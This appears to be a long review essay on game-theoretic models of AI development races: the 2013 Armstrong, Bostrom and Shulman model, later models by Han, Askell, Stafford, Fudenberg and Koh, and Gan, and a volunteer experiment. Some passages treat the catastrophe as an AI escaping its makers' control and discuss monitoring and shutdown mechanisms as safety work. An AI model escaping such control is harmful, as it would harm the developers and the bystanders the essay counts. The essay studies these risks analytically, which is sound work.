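A more awkward objection is that some safety research makes AI more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which could help overseers but also help developers build more capable and riskier systems. They consider some safety work separable from capability, including tools that detect harmful output, testing protocols, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. Reliability improvements, methods for supervising very capable systems, and alignment research that needs an advanced understanding of AI are harder to separate. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers present capability advances as safety advances.

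Such research can do net harm even when it works. Suppose a dangerous model is 24 months away and researchers solve one safety problem a month, so they will have solved 24 before it arrives. A new technique then solves three extra problems at once but makes the model arrive four months sooner. The researchers now have 20 months and will have solved 23 problems in total. If the technique made the model arrive only two months sooner, they would have solved 25.

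Gan models a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and a regulator that tries to reduce the chance of catastrophe without taking too much service from customers. In one scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about two months' usual service, much of the extra safety work is done early, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. Gan stresses that these numbers come from assumed risks and are not estimates. The more useful result is that, in the cases tested, a regulator loses little by committing to a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capability. In that case, the chosen share may cause much larger losses than expected.

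Both objections support funding much the same work. Companies have a private reason to fund research that improves their products, whatever they call it. Testing, monitoring and incident response are less profitable and less likely to hasten the danger, so outside money probably does the most good there. The exception is work on controlling very capable systems. It may be indispensable even though it is hard to separate from capability research, so funders have to judge such projects individually.

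### Institutes, pooled funds and publication

A public institute suits best-effort research and the testing of other people's models. It prevents free-riding at home because a government can tax everyone who benefits. It doesn't prevent free-riding between countries, since when British testers find a flaw and the developer repairs it, the model becomes safer for foreigners too. Government research budgets also fell in 2025, by 2.7 per cent after inflation across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by 7.8 per cent in the United States, according to IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026). Research spending by large software and computer services companies rose by 23 per cent in the first half of 2026. Jones has suggested raising funds by taxing the specialised chips used for AI.

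Private donors fill some of the gap, but Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that many of them hold much of their wealth in AI companies. If those companies lost most of their value, safety research might lose its donors. One person Chen consulted replied that this might not matter, since the money would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled.

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, as the five in the example would if each promised 2 on condition that the others did the same. Such a fund needs no legislation and draws on people who know the technology. Its contributors would still ignore most of the benefit to the public, and they would be tempted to steer the money towards research that helps their products. Independent trustees could resist such steering, provided the companies could not withdraw their money whenever they disliked a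 grant.

Once somebody has paid to develop a method, publication spreads it cheaply. In April 2026, Anthropic published a safety research project that nine copies of its Claude model had carried out for about $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The copies closed 97 per cent of the performance gap on their task, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. Any rival could learn from the result for free. But Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could discourage private research, because a company that must give away its discoveries has less reason to pay for them. Public funding that requires open results avoids this problem. For methods that might also help an attacker or a military rival, Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries or disclosing only the less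 sensitive parts.

Publishing a safety method also doesn't oblige anyone to use it. If the method makes a model slower or more expensive to run, a developer that is afraid of losing customers can leave it out.

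## The first formal model of an AI race

Before anyone modelled an AI race mathematically, people argued about it by analogy with nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) took up a dispute over whether regulation could slow the development of AI. Sceptics thought competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

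Shulman and Armstrong (2011) named one large difference from nuclear weapons, which is that merely developing AI might cause a catastrophe. An accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go to the winner, so states choosing between speed and safety would face a collective action problem. An AI treaty would also be harder to police, because nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, conspicuous equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Shulman and Armstrong promised a mathematical model of the race, and one with much the same elements appeared two years later.

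### Capability minus safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

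Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety of 0.7, which gives it a score of 0.2. Its rival has a capability of 0.6 but chooses a safety of 0.3, so it scores 0.3 and wins. The less capable team has built the AI, and there is a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, is how much the team loses by a rival's success. Teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

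The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to risk-taking. At μ = 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the difference between the strongest and weakest possible teams. At μ = 5, it gains only a fifth of that difference.

### When no team knows its own strength

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Under this assumption, every team faces the same choice. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, all the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

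If two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 have both set their safety at 0.8, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, because its AI will work with probability 0.8 and a rival's success is worth nothing. The higher chance of winning is therefore worth 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its safety.

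Its rival does the same. Both stop cutting precautions at a safety of 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are both 0.005. Below 0.5, a team would do better to add precautions, because winning is worth little if the AI will probably end in disaster.

In general, a small cut ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*. These are equal when

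*s* = μ/(*en*).

The disaster risk is then 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals seldom wins, so its carelessness seldom does harm. With five teams, the expected loss from a cut is only ε/5, but the cut advances the team as much as it would with two.

### A race with no outside victim

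Everyone in this model is a competitor. A disaster gives every team the worst possible result, so the team that causes it loses as much as any other. The teams know exactly how dangerous their AI is and still race, whereas critics of the externality argument say that developers who understood the danger would not join a race that could kill them.

In the two-team example, if both teams take full precautions, each wins half the time and gets an average payoff of 0.5. At the equilibrium, each gets only 0.25. But if one team takes full precautions, the other does best by cutting its safety to about 0.82, which raises its own average payoff to 0.54 and lowers its rival's to 0.34. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both teams would prefer full safety to the equilibrium, but each would cut its own safety even if it were certain the other would not.

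The result depends on the numbers. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, both teams take full precautions without any agreement.

A team with no rivals would also choose total safety, because the only drawback of precautions in this model is that they lower a team's score in the race. A real monopolist might be less careful, since outsiders could bear most of the loss. Adding outsiders to the model would make each disaster worse without changing what the teams do. The model therefore separates the effect of rivalry from that of the externality, and rivalry alone is enough to produce a dangerous race.

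### When teams know more

Now suppose each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals' capabilities. In equilibrium its safety level is

*s* = *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)),

up to a maximum of 1. A weak team cuts deeply because it would rarely win otherwise, so the extra danger rarely matters to it, while the cut may carry it past a rival. Stronger teams can afford more precautions, but not so many that a slightly weaker team overtakes them. The most capable team still wins.

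With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The better of the two has a capability of 2/3 on average, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the disaster risk is 67 per cent. For *n* teams the average capability of the best is *n*μ/(*n* + 1), and the risk is

1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(1 + *e*(*n* − 1))).

This holds until μ reaches 1 + *e*(*n* − 1). Beyond that point the strongest teams take full precautions, and the risk is (1 + *e*(*n* − 1))ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ).

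If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up holds back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. If its lead is at least as large as *e*, it takes full precautions.

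The top two teams are μ/(*n* + 1) apart on average, so the risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is no larger than *e*. When μ is larger, some leaders have more of a lead than they need, and the risk is

1 − (μⁿ⁺¹ − (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

The table gives the disaster risk from these formulas in five cases.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
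|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

### Why knowledge is dangerous

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength, and the formulas give the same result for any number of competing teams and any positive enmity. This surprised Armstrong and colleagues, but it is easiest to understand in the second row, where teams that know nothing already take full precautions. A team that learns it is strong therefore cannot become any safer. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front.

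In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues go further and claim that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. That is too strong, as they acknowledge later in the paper. In the second and third rows, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, because a team that is far ahead can take fewer risks only if it can see its lead.

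At μ = 5 the order is reversed. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which means all its rivals must be weak too, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. Two very capable teams can easily be close, so the chance that the winner takes risks shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

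This result concerns information about capability, not about precautions. A developer can let inspectors check its safety measures without showing rivals how close it is to finishing. So the result is not a general argument for secrecy, and it is consistent with the idea that openness helps in an assurance game.

### When more teams help

Extra teams increase the danger when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, and when they know every team's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. This is because the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

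The benefit is small in most cases. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when μ exceeds about 3.8, and by then the risk with two teams is only about 5 per cent. At that enmity, going from two teams to five never lowers the risk by as much as 2 percentage points, but at μ = 1 it raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations, and somebody would then have to ensure that the separated teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

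They also write that more teams will certainly make things worse when μ is low. Under their formula, however, five teams are safer than two even at μ = 1 if enmity is below about 0.09, so counting competitors is not enough to tell how dangerous a race is.

### What the authors recommended

Armstrong and colleagues' first recommendation was to reduce enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, starting joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Later writers added profit-sharing to the model, which gives each team a stake in its rivals' success.

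Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three versions of the model but does not always eliminate it. When two teams know only their own capabilities and μ = 1, the risk falls towards 33 per cent as enmity approaches zero. Even then, a strong team that took full precautions on its own would lose to a weaker and more careless one, so the teams need a way to act together as well as goodwill. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that friendlier teams might agree to leave the equilibrium when the race is especially dangerous.

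The second recommendation was to encourage teams to merge. At μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 60 per cent to zero if teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, but only from 67 to 42 per cent if they know everyone's. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and start assisting it, which would work in much the same way.

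The third was to favour kinds of AI in which a team gains little by taking risks, which in the model means a higher μ. Armstrong and colleagues thought there was little anyone could do about μ, since it depends largely on the technology, and that the best hope was to steer research towards safer approaches early. They may have been too pessimistic, because a new safety method that halved the points a team gives up for each unit of safety would have the same effect as doubling μ. In the first row of the table, it would lower the risk from 50 per cent to zero for teams that know nothing and from 67 to 33 per cent for teams that know their own capability. Research that reduces what teams give up for safety could therefore make a race safer even if the teams remain just as hostile.

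Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams share what they know when μ and enmity are low and keep it secret otherwise. They expected to have little influence over what teams share, and they warned that secrecy could undermine the trust that an agreement needs. Developers know more than they did in 2013 because they can now compare their models on the same tests, so the case in which nobody knows anything is probably unachievable.

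Bostrom returned to the AI race in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading guide to the book, he argued that collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most. This is difficult because few people see the project as important at that stage.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that an AI built without any precautions is certain to cause a disaster. This makes the risks high from the start, so the percentages are not forecasts. Suppose a completely careless team had only a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, teams that knew nothing would then drop every precaution, because each one would add too little safety to justify falling behind. A milder danger can therefore make teams more reckless and still reduce the overall risk, which in this case would fall from 50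 per cent to 10.

The teams also choose only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe each team repeatedly cutting its precautions a little in response to the others, but their model calculates only the end result. Real developers make such decisions repeatedly over years, so they can restore a precaution when a rival does, punish a rival that cheats, or become more careful as the danger becomes obvious. Any of these could make the outcome better than the model predicts.

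In a comment published in *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models. The trade-off between safety and speed is also not necessarily fixed. If customers reward careful companies, or if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods, safety and capability may support each other. As with alignment work, this is more likely for everyday reliability than for precautions against catastrophe.

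The model assumes that the developer with the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that when developers know everyone's capability rather than just their own, the danger is greater only if small leads come close to deciding the race. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it leaves out the danger that each extra developer adds even when nobody cuts precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), who published the model in *AI and Society*, cautioned that its practical lessons depend on whether the results survive more realistic analysis.

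The assumption most likely to make the model too optimistic is that every team knows how dangerous its own AI is. In the model, a team that chooses a safety of 0.5 knows that it is accepting a 50 per cent chance of disaster. In reality some teams would greatly underestimate the danger and cut precautions that a better-informed team would keep, which would make them more likely to win. The winner is therefore disproportionately likely to have underestimated the danger, even if the average team has judged it correctly. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong had similarly expected the states with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitudes to it, to be more likely to take the lead.

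## What later race models changed

In the 2013 model, developers could not watch each other, wait, slow down or retaliate. Later modellers added these options one or two at a time, which reversed some of the 2013 conclusions and left others unchanged.

### A race with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety procedures, which cost money, or ignores them and works *s* times as fast. The first to finish the last round takes a large prize, and developers who finish together share it. A developer that ignores safety in every round loses all its gains with probability *p*. Developers tend to copy competitors who are doing better, so the results show which behaviour spreads.

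Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, *p* is 60 per cent, and the race is so short that only the final prize matters. Payoffs are averaged over time, so a prize counts as 1 if won at the safe pace and 1.5 if won at the careless pace. Two safe developers get 0.5 each. Two careless developers get 0.75 each if nothing goes wrong, but only 0.3 each on average once the risk is included. A careless developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize.

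| A developer's average payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Careless** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. More generally, two safe developers do better than two careless ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent here, but safe habits prevail only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent. Between those figures, carelessness prevails even though every developer would be better off if all were safe. With five developers, the upper figure rises to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to contain somebody careless.

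Within that range, the race becomes an assurance game once *p* passes 67 per cent, because a careless developer facing a safe one then gets less than 0.5 and would rather be safe too. Carelessness still spreads up to 78 per cent because a safe developer that meets a careless one gets nothing. Trust between developers could therefore lead them to choose safety when *p* is between 67 and 78 per cent, but not when it is lower.

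Han and colleagues also include developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. This kind of reciprocity protects cooperation in many repeated games, but it makes no difference in a short race, because a developer that cheats in the first round gains a lead that retaliation cannot undo. Reciprocity helps a lot in a long race, where each round's profits matter more than a distant prize. If the market in each round is worth four times the cost of safety and nobody catches cheats, their formulas imply that reciprocators hold out against careless rivals once *p* exceeds 25 per cent, while developers that are always safe need a *p* above 64 per cent.

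In the main version of the model the risk is private, because a disaster wipes out only the careless developer's gains. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the safe rival loses out too, and the limits for a short race stayed the same. But this adds little harm, because the safe rival has already lost the prize, and neither version counts harm to anyone outside the race. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when *p* is below 33 per cent, because the developers are collectively better off being careless, but this doesn't follow if a disaster could kill bystanders.

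In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues dropped the assumption that every developer competes with every other. Putting the developers on a grid, where each competes only with its neighbours, changed almost nothing. But when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, carelessness became much less common and the need for regulation shrank. The simulations had at least 100 players, though, so it is unclear how well this finding applies to frontier AI, where only a handful of companies compete.

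### Changing the payoffs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask what would make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. They define a collective action problem as one in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each party expects to do better by defecting, given what it thinks the others will do. This definition covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game.

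They name five factors that favour cooperation:

- high trust between developers;
- large shared gains if all cooperate;
- small losses for a developer that cooperates while others don't;
- small gains for a developer that exploits the others' cooperation;
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

In an invented example, two developers get 3 each if both are careful and 1 each if both are careless, while a careless developer facing a careful one gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by being careless even if it trusts its rival to be careful. If customers punish carelessness, so that a careless developer facing a careful one gets only 2, the best reply to a careful rival is to be careful too. The game is then an assurance game, and a developer will be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful.

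Raising the shared gains above 4 would also have changed the game. The other two payoffs mostly affect how much trust developers need. If a careful developer that meets a careless one gets 0.5 instead of 0, it needs only a one-in-three chance that its rival will be careful. Lowering the payoff when both are careless from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect. So it makes sense to work first on what a developer gains by cheating, and then on trust.

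Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They concede that their argument depends on there being at least a moderate advantage to being first, which AI may not offer. In some industries, companies do better by arriving second and learning from the leader's mistakes.

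### Laggards, and safety research that backfires

In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states instead of companies. Each state's technical knowledge grows randomly over time, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a safer version of the technology, or deploy a more capable version that is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster for both states.

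The danger of a close race depends on how hostile the states are. If they are only moderately hostile, or one is hopelessly behind, the laggard does not cut corners to win, and the risk is lower than if the two were level. If they are very hostile and the laggard is just close enough to win by cutting corners, it does so, and the risk falls once it catches up. Export controls that keep a very hostile rival slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than letting it catch up. Greater hostility raises the risk whenever it has any effect, as in the 2013 model.

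Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values victory at 1 and disaster at −2. A cautious version of the technology gives it a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 2 per cent chance of disaster, for an expected value of 0.36. A bold version gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, for an expected value of 0.20, so the state deploys the cautious one. If researchers then halve the bold version's risk of disaster, its expected value rises to 0.40, the state switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 10 per cent. The research would reduce the danger only if it cut the bold version's risk to below 2 per cent.

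When a technology becomes safer, competitors may take more risks with it, which economists call risk compensation. This weakens the case for relying on safety research to make a race less dangerous, although Stafford and colleagues find that once a technology is safe enough, further improvements do reduce the risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they were already taking the riskier option.

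### Two firms that can slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to an all-out race. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm advances. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing here means that the firms advance together exactly as fast as the threshold rises, which carries no risk.

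Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's own racing raises its profits by 20 per cent a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 10 per cent, and the threshold rises at half of racing speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both pace. Suppose also that the annual hazard does not depend on how far above the threshold the firms are. There are then three possibilities.

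| Annual hazard above the threshold | What can last | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only | The extra growth from racing outweighs the danger to profits |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but only if the other paces too |
| Above 10% | Pacing only | A firm in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival won't |

The lower limit, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the difference in growth between both firms racing and both pacing. Below it, a firm that races gets at least what joint racing would bring, whatever its rival does, so no threat can deter it. The upper limit, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a leader gives up by slowing alone to the threshold's speed, half of 20 per cent. Here *g* is the threshold's speed as a fraction of racing speed, α is the growth a firm gets from its own racing, and β is the growth it loses to its rival's racing.

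In the middle range, the firms play something close to an assurance game. They can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing, and the threat is credible because racing is also a stable outcome. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth while waiting for it.

Greater danger also favours pacing, but the firms still race at a hazard of 4 per cent a year, when the chance of disaster within ten years is about one in three. They race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about other people's losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

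The pacing outcome also depends on where the firms start. If their technology is already far above the threshold, they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race on, even at hazards where they would otherwise have paced. The threshold rises at a fixed rate, so the firms in the model can neither speed up safety research nor neglect it.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

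AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, during which a firm's progress is invisible to its rival and earns nothing. A firm that has promised to pace its development can secretly race for the length of the lag. Its rival then notices and starts racing too, but the first firm keeps its lead, and the higher profits that go with it, until a disaster occurs.

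In the middle range, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, their formula puts the longest workable lag at about eight years if the hazard is 8 per cent, about two years at 6 per cent and about one year at 5.5 per cent. Secrecy therefore does the most damage where the firms were only just willing to pace. Below the range pacing fails however short the lag, and above it pacing can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within a company could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

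Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose 2013 model found that teams were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager had already limited that finding to races in which a small lead is close to decisive. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that it also depends on teams choosing only once. In the 2013 model, this means a team that learns it is behind can only gamble. Firms that can respond to each other can use the same knowledge to enforce a promise.

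### Separating the prize from the ignored hazard

Developers may go too fast because a catastrophe would also hurt others (the externality) or because they want to beat their rivals (the prize motive). In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each contributes.

His model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI automates the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

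Consider a developer deciding whether to delay by a month. It loses 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because profits arrive later, and another 2.5 per cent because its chance of the prize falls. In return the danger falls, but the developer counts the benefit to only one of the three businesses at risk. It therefore accepts the delay only if the month is worth three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent, in reduced hazard. (Hazard here is the danger added up month by month, which for small risks is nearly the same as the probability of catastrophe.) In general a racing developer requires a reduction of

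*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start, and π the prize's share of what the industry will finally be worth. Under a common rule nobody loses ground to a rival and all three businesses count, so a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough. Of the 8.3 per cent, impatience accounts for 0.25, the ignored hazard for 0.5 and the prize for 7.5.

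| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

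Removing the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if developers already count all the hazard they add, doing so closes only the remaining 39 per cent. Gan averages the results from the two orders and attributes 65 per cent of the gap to the prize. The prize and the failure to count all the hazard multiply each other's effects, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives gains from speed three times as much weight relative to it. Either factor alone would lead to far slower research than the two together.

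Requiring more safety research reduces risk less than limiting speed does. If every developer had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, racing developers would spend the remaining 75 per cent on capability research, and the risk would be 53.6 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, it would be 4.1 per cent. Risk compensation appears here too. When safety research becomes more productive, racing developers speed up, which cancels roughly 30 per cent of the benefit.

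### One developer's restraint

If one of Gan's three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of this fall comes from the restrained developer's own work becoming safer. If its rivals had not reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent. A milder limit on one developer achieves only a slightly larger share of what the same limit on all three would achieve. Cutting one developer's capability research to 10 per cent lowers the risk to 68 per cent, while applying that limit to all three would lower it to 52 per cent.

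Rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small act of restraint, depending on the size of the prize. They slow a little if the prize is large compared with the value of surviving as a business, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two cases.

He also finds that the developers would slow to the common rule's pace on their own if each published every capability finding immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. But he notes that in practice developers publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would also read what they published. His model treats the danger as AI escaping its makers' control, so it leaves out people who might misuse the published findings.

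### How much rests on assumed numbers

Gan's main inputs are assumptions, not measurements. He takes the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the head start to make them do so. The prize's large share of the 8.3 per cent therefore results mostly from that assumption, as he acknowledges.

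If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The prize's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 per cent, which makes the ignored hazard the larger cause. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, or takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value for the head start makes developers choose 50 per cent. Developers still race as fast as they can if the head start keeps its original strength and takeoff lasts only nine months.

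The case for delay also depends on safety knowledge growing over time. Gan assumes that half of this knowledge would accumulate at the normal rate even if no computing power were devoted to it. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow development. The 69-month pace is also not the best one for society, because the common rule in the model maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out both the deaths of outsiders and any losses to customers from waiting.

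### How many developers?

In Gan's model, developers race faster when there are more of them. Two developers use 11 per cent of their computing power for capability research and run a 53 per cent risk, while four or five use 95 per cent and run an 81 per cent risk. These figures assume that the number of developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, developers may individually slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

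Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to Gan, they find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. Their model describes existing companies breaking up or merging, while Gan's describes a new company arriving with its own computers, so theirs would be more useful to a competition authority deciding whether to allow a merger.

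### Where the models agree

In all of these models, the race becomes more dangerous when developers have more to gain from beating their rivals, whether this is called enmity, a prize or a first-mover advantage. Developers can also all prefer a safer outcome and still fail to reach it. Neither result requires anyone to be ignorant of the danger or indifferent to their own survival. Adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous, although there are exceptions in the 2013 model.

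The effect of safety research is less certain. It makes the race less intense in the 2013 model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, but partly offsets its own benefit in the models of Gan and of Stafford and colleagues. The result depends on whether developers can use the added safety to go faster. The percentages are the least reliable results, since every model starts from assumed numbers for the danger.

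The most important disagreement for policy is over whether a voluntary pledge to slow down would hold. Gan concludes that it would not, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it sometimes would. In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and keep it, so nobody can punish a cheat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can retaliate, and the slowdown lasts if the danger to their own profits is high enough and they discover cheating soon enough. A pledge between real companies is therefore more credible if each can see what the others are training and can respond before a secret lead becomes permanent.

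## Do competing developers cut safety? The evidence

In the race models, rivalry can make carelessness profitable, but real developers may not behave that way. Researchers have tested the idea in experiments with volunteers, run role-playing exercises and asked experts about it. How AI companies behave is more direct evidence, but they seldom fully explain why they shortened a test or stopped a training run.

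### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online game based on a race like the one Han and colleagues had modelled. The main analysis covers 338 paid volunteers, each playing a company with one rival. In every round, each player chose a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe one, which took them 1.5 steps forward and immediately paid slightly more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it.

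A winner who had made unsafe moves might suffer a setback and lose everything he had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of his moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on his group. If the maximum was 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time ran a 30 per cent risk.

The data supported neither of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They had expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They had also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe.

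| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe moves after the first round | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

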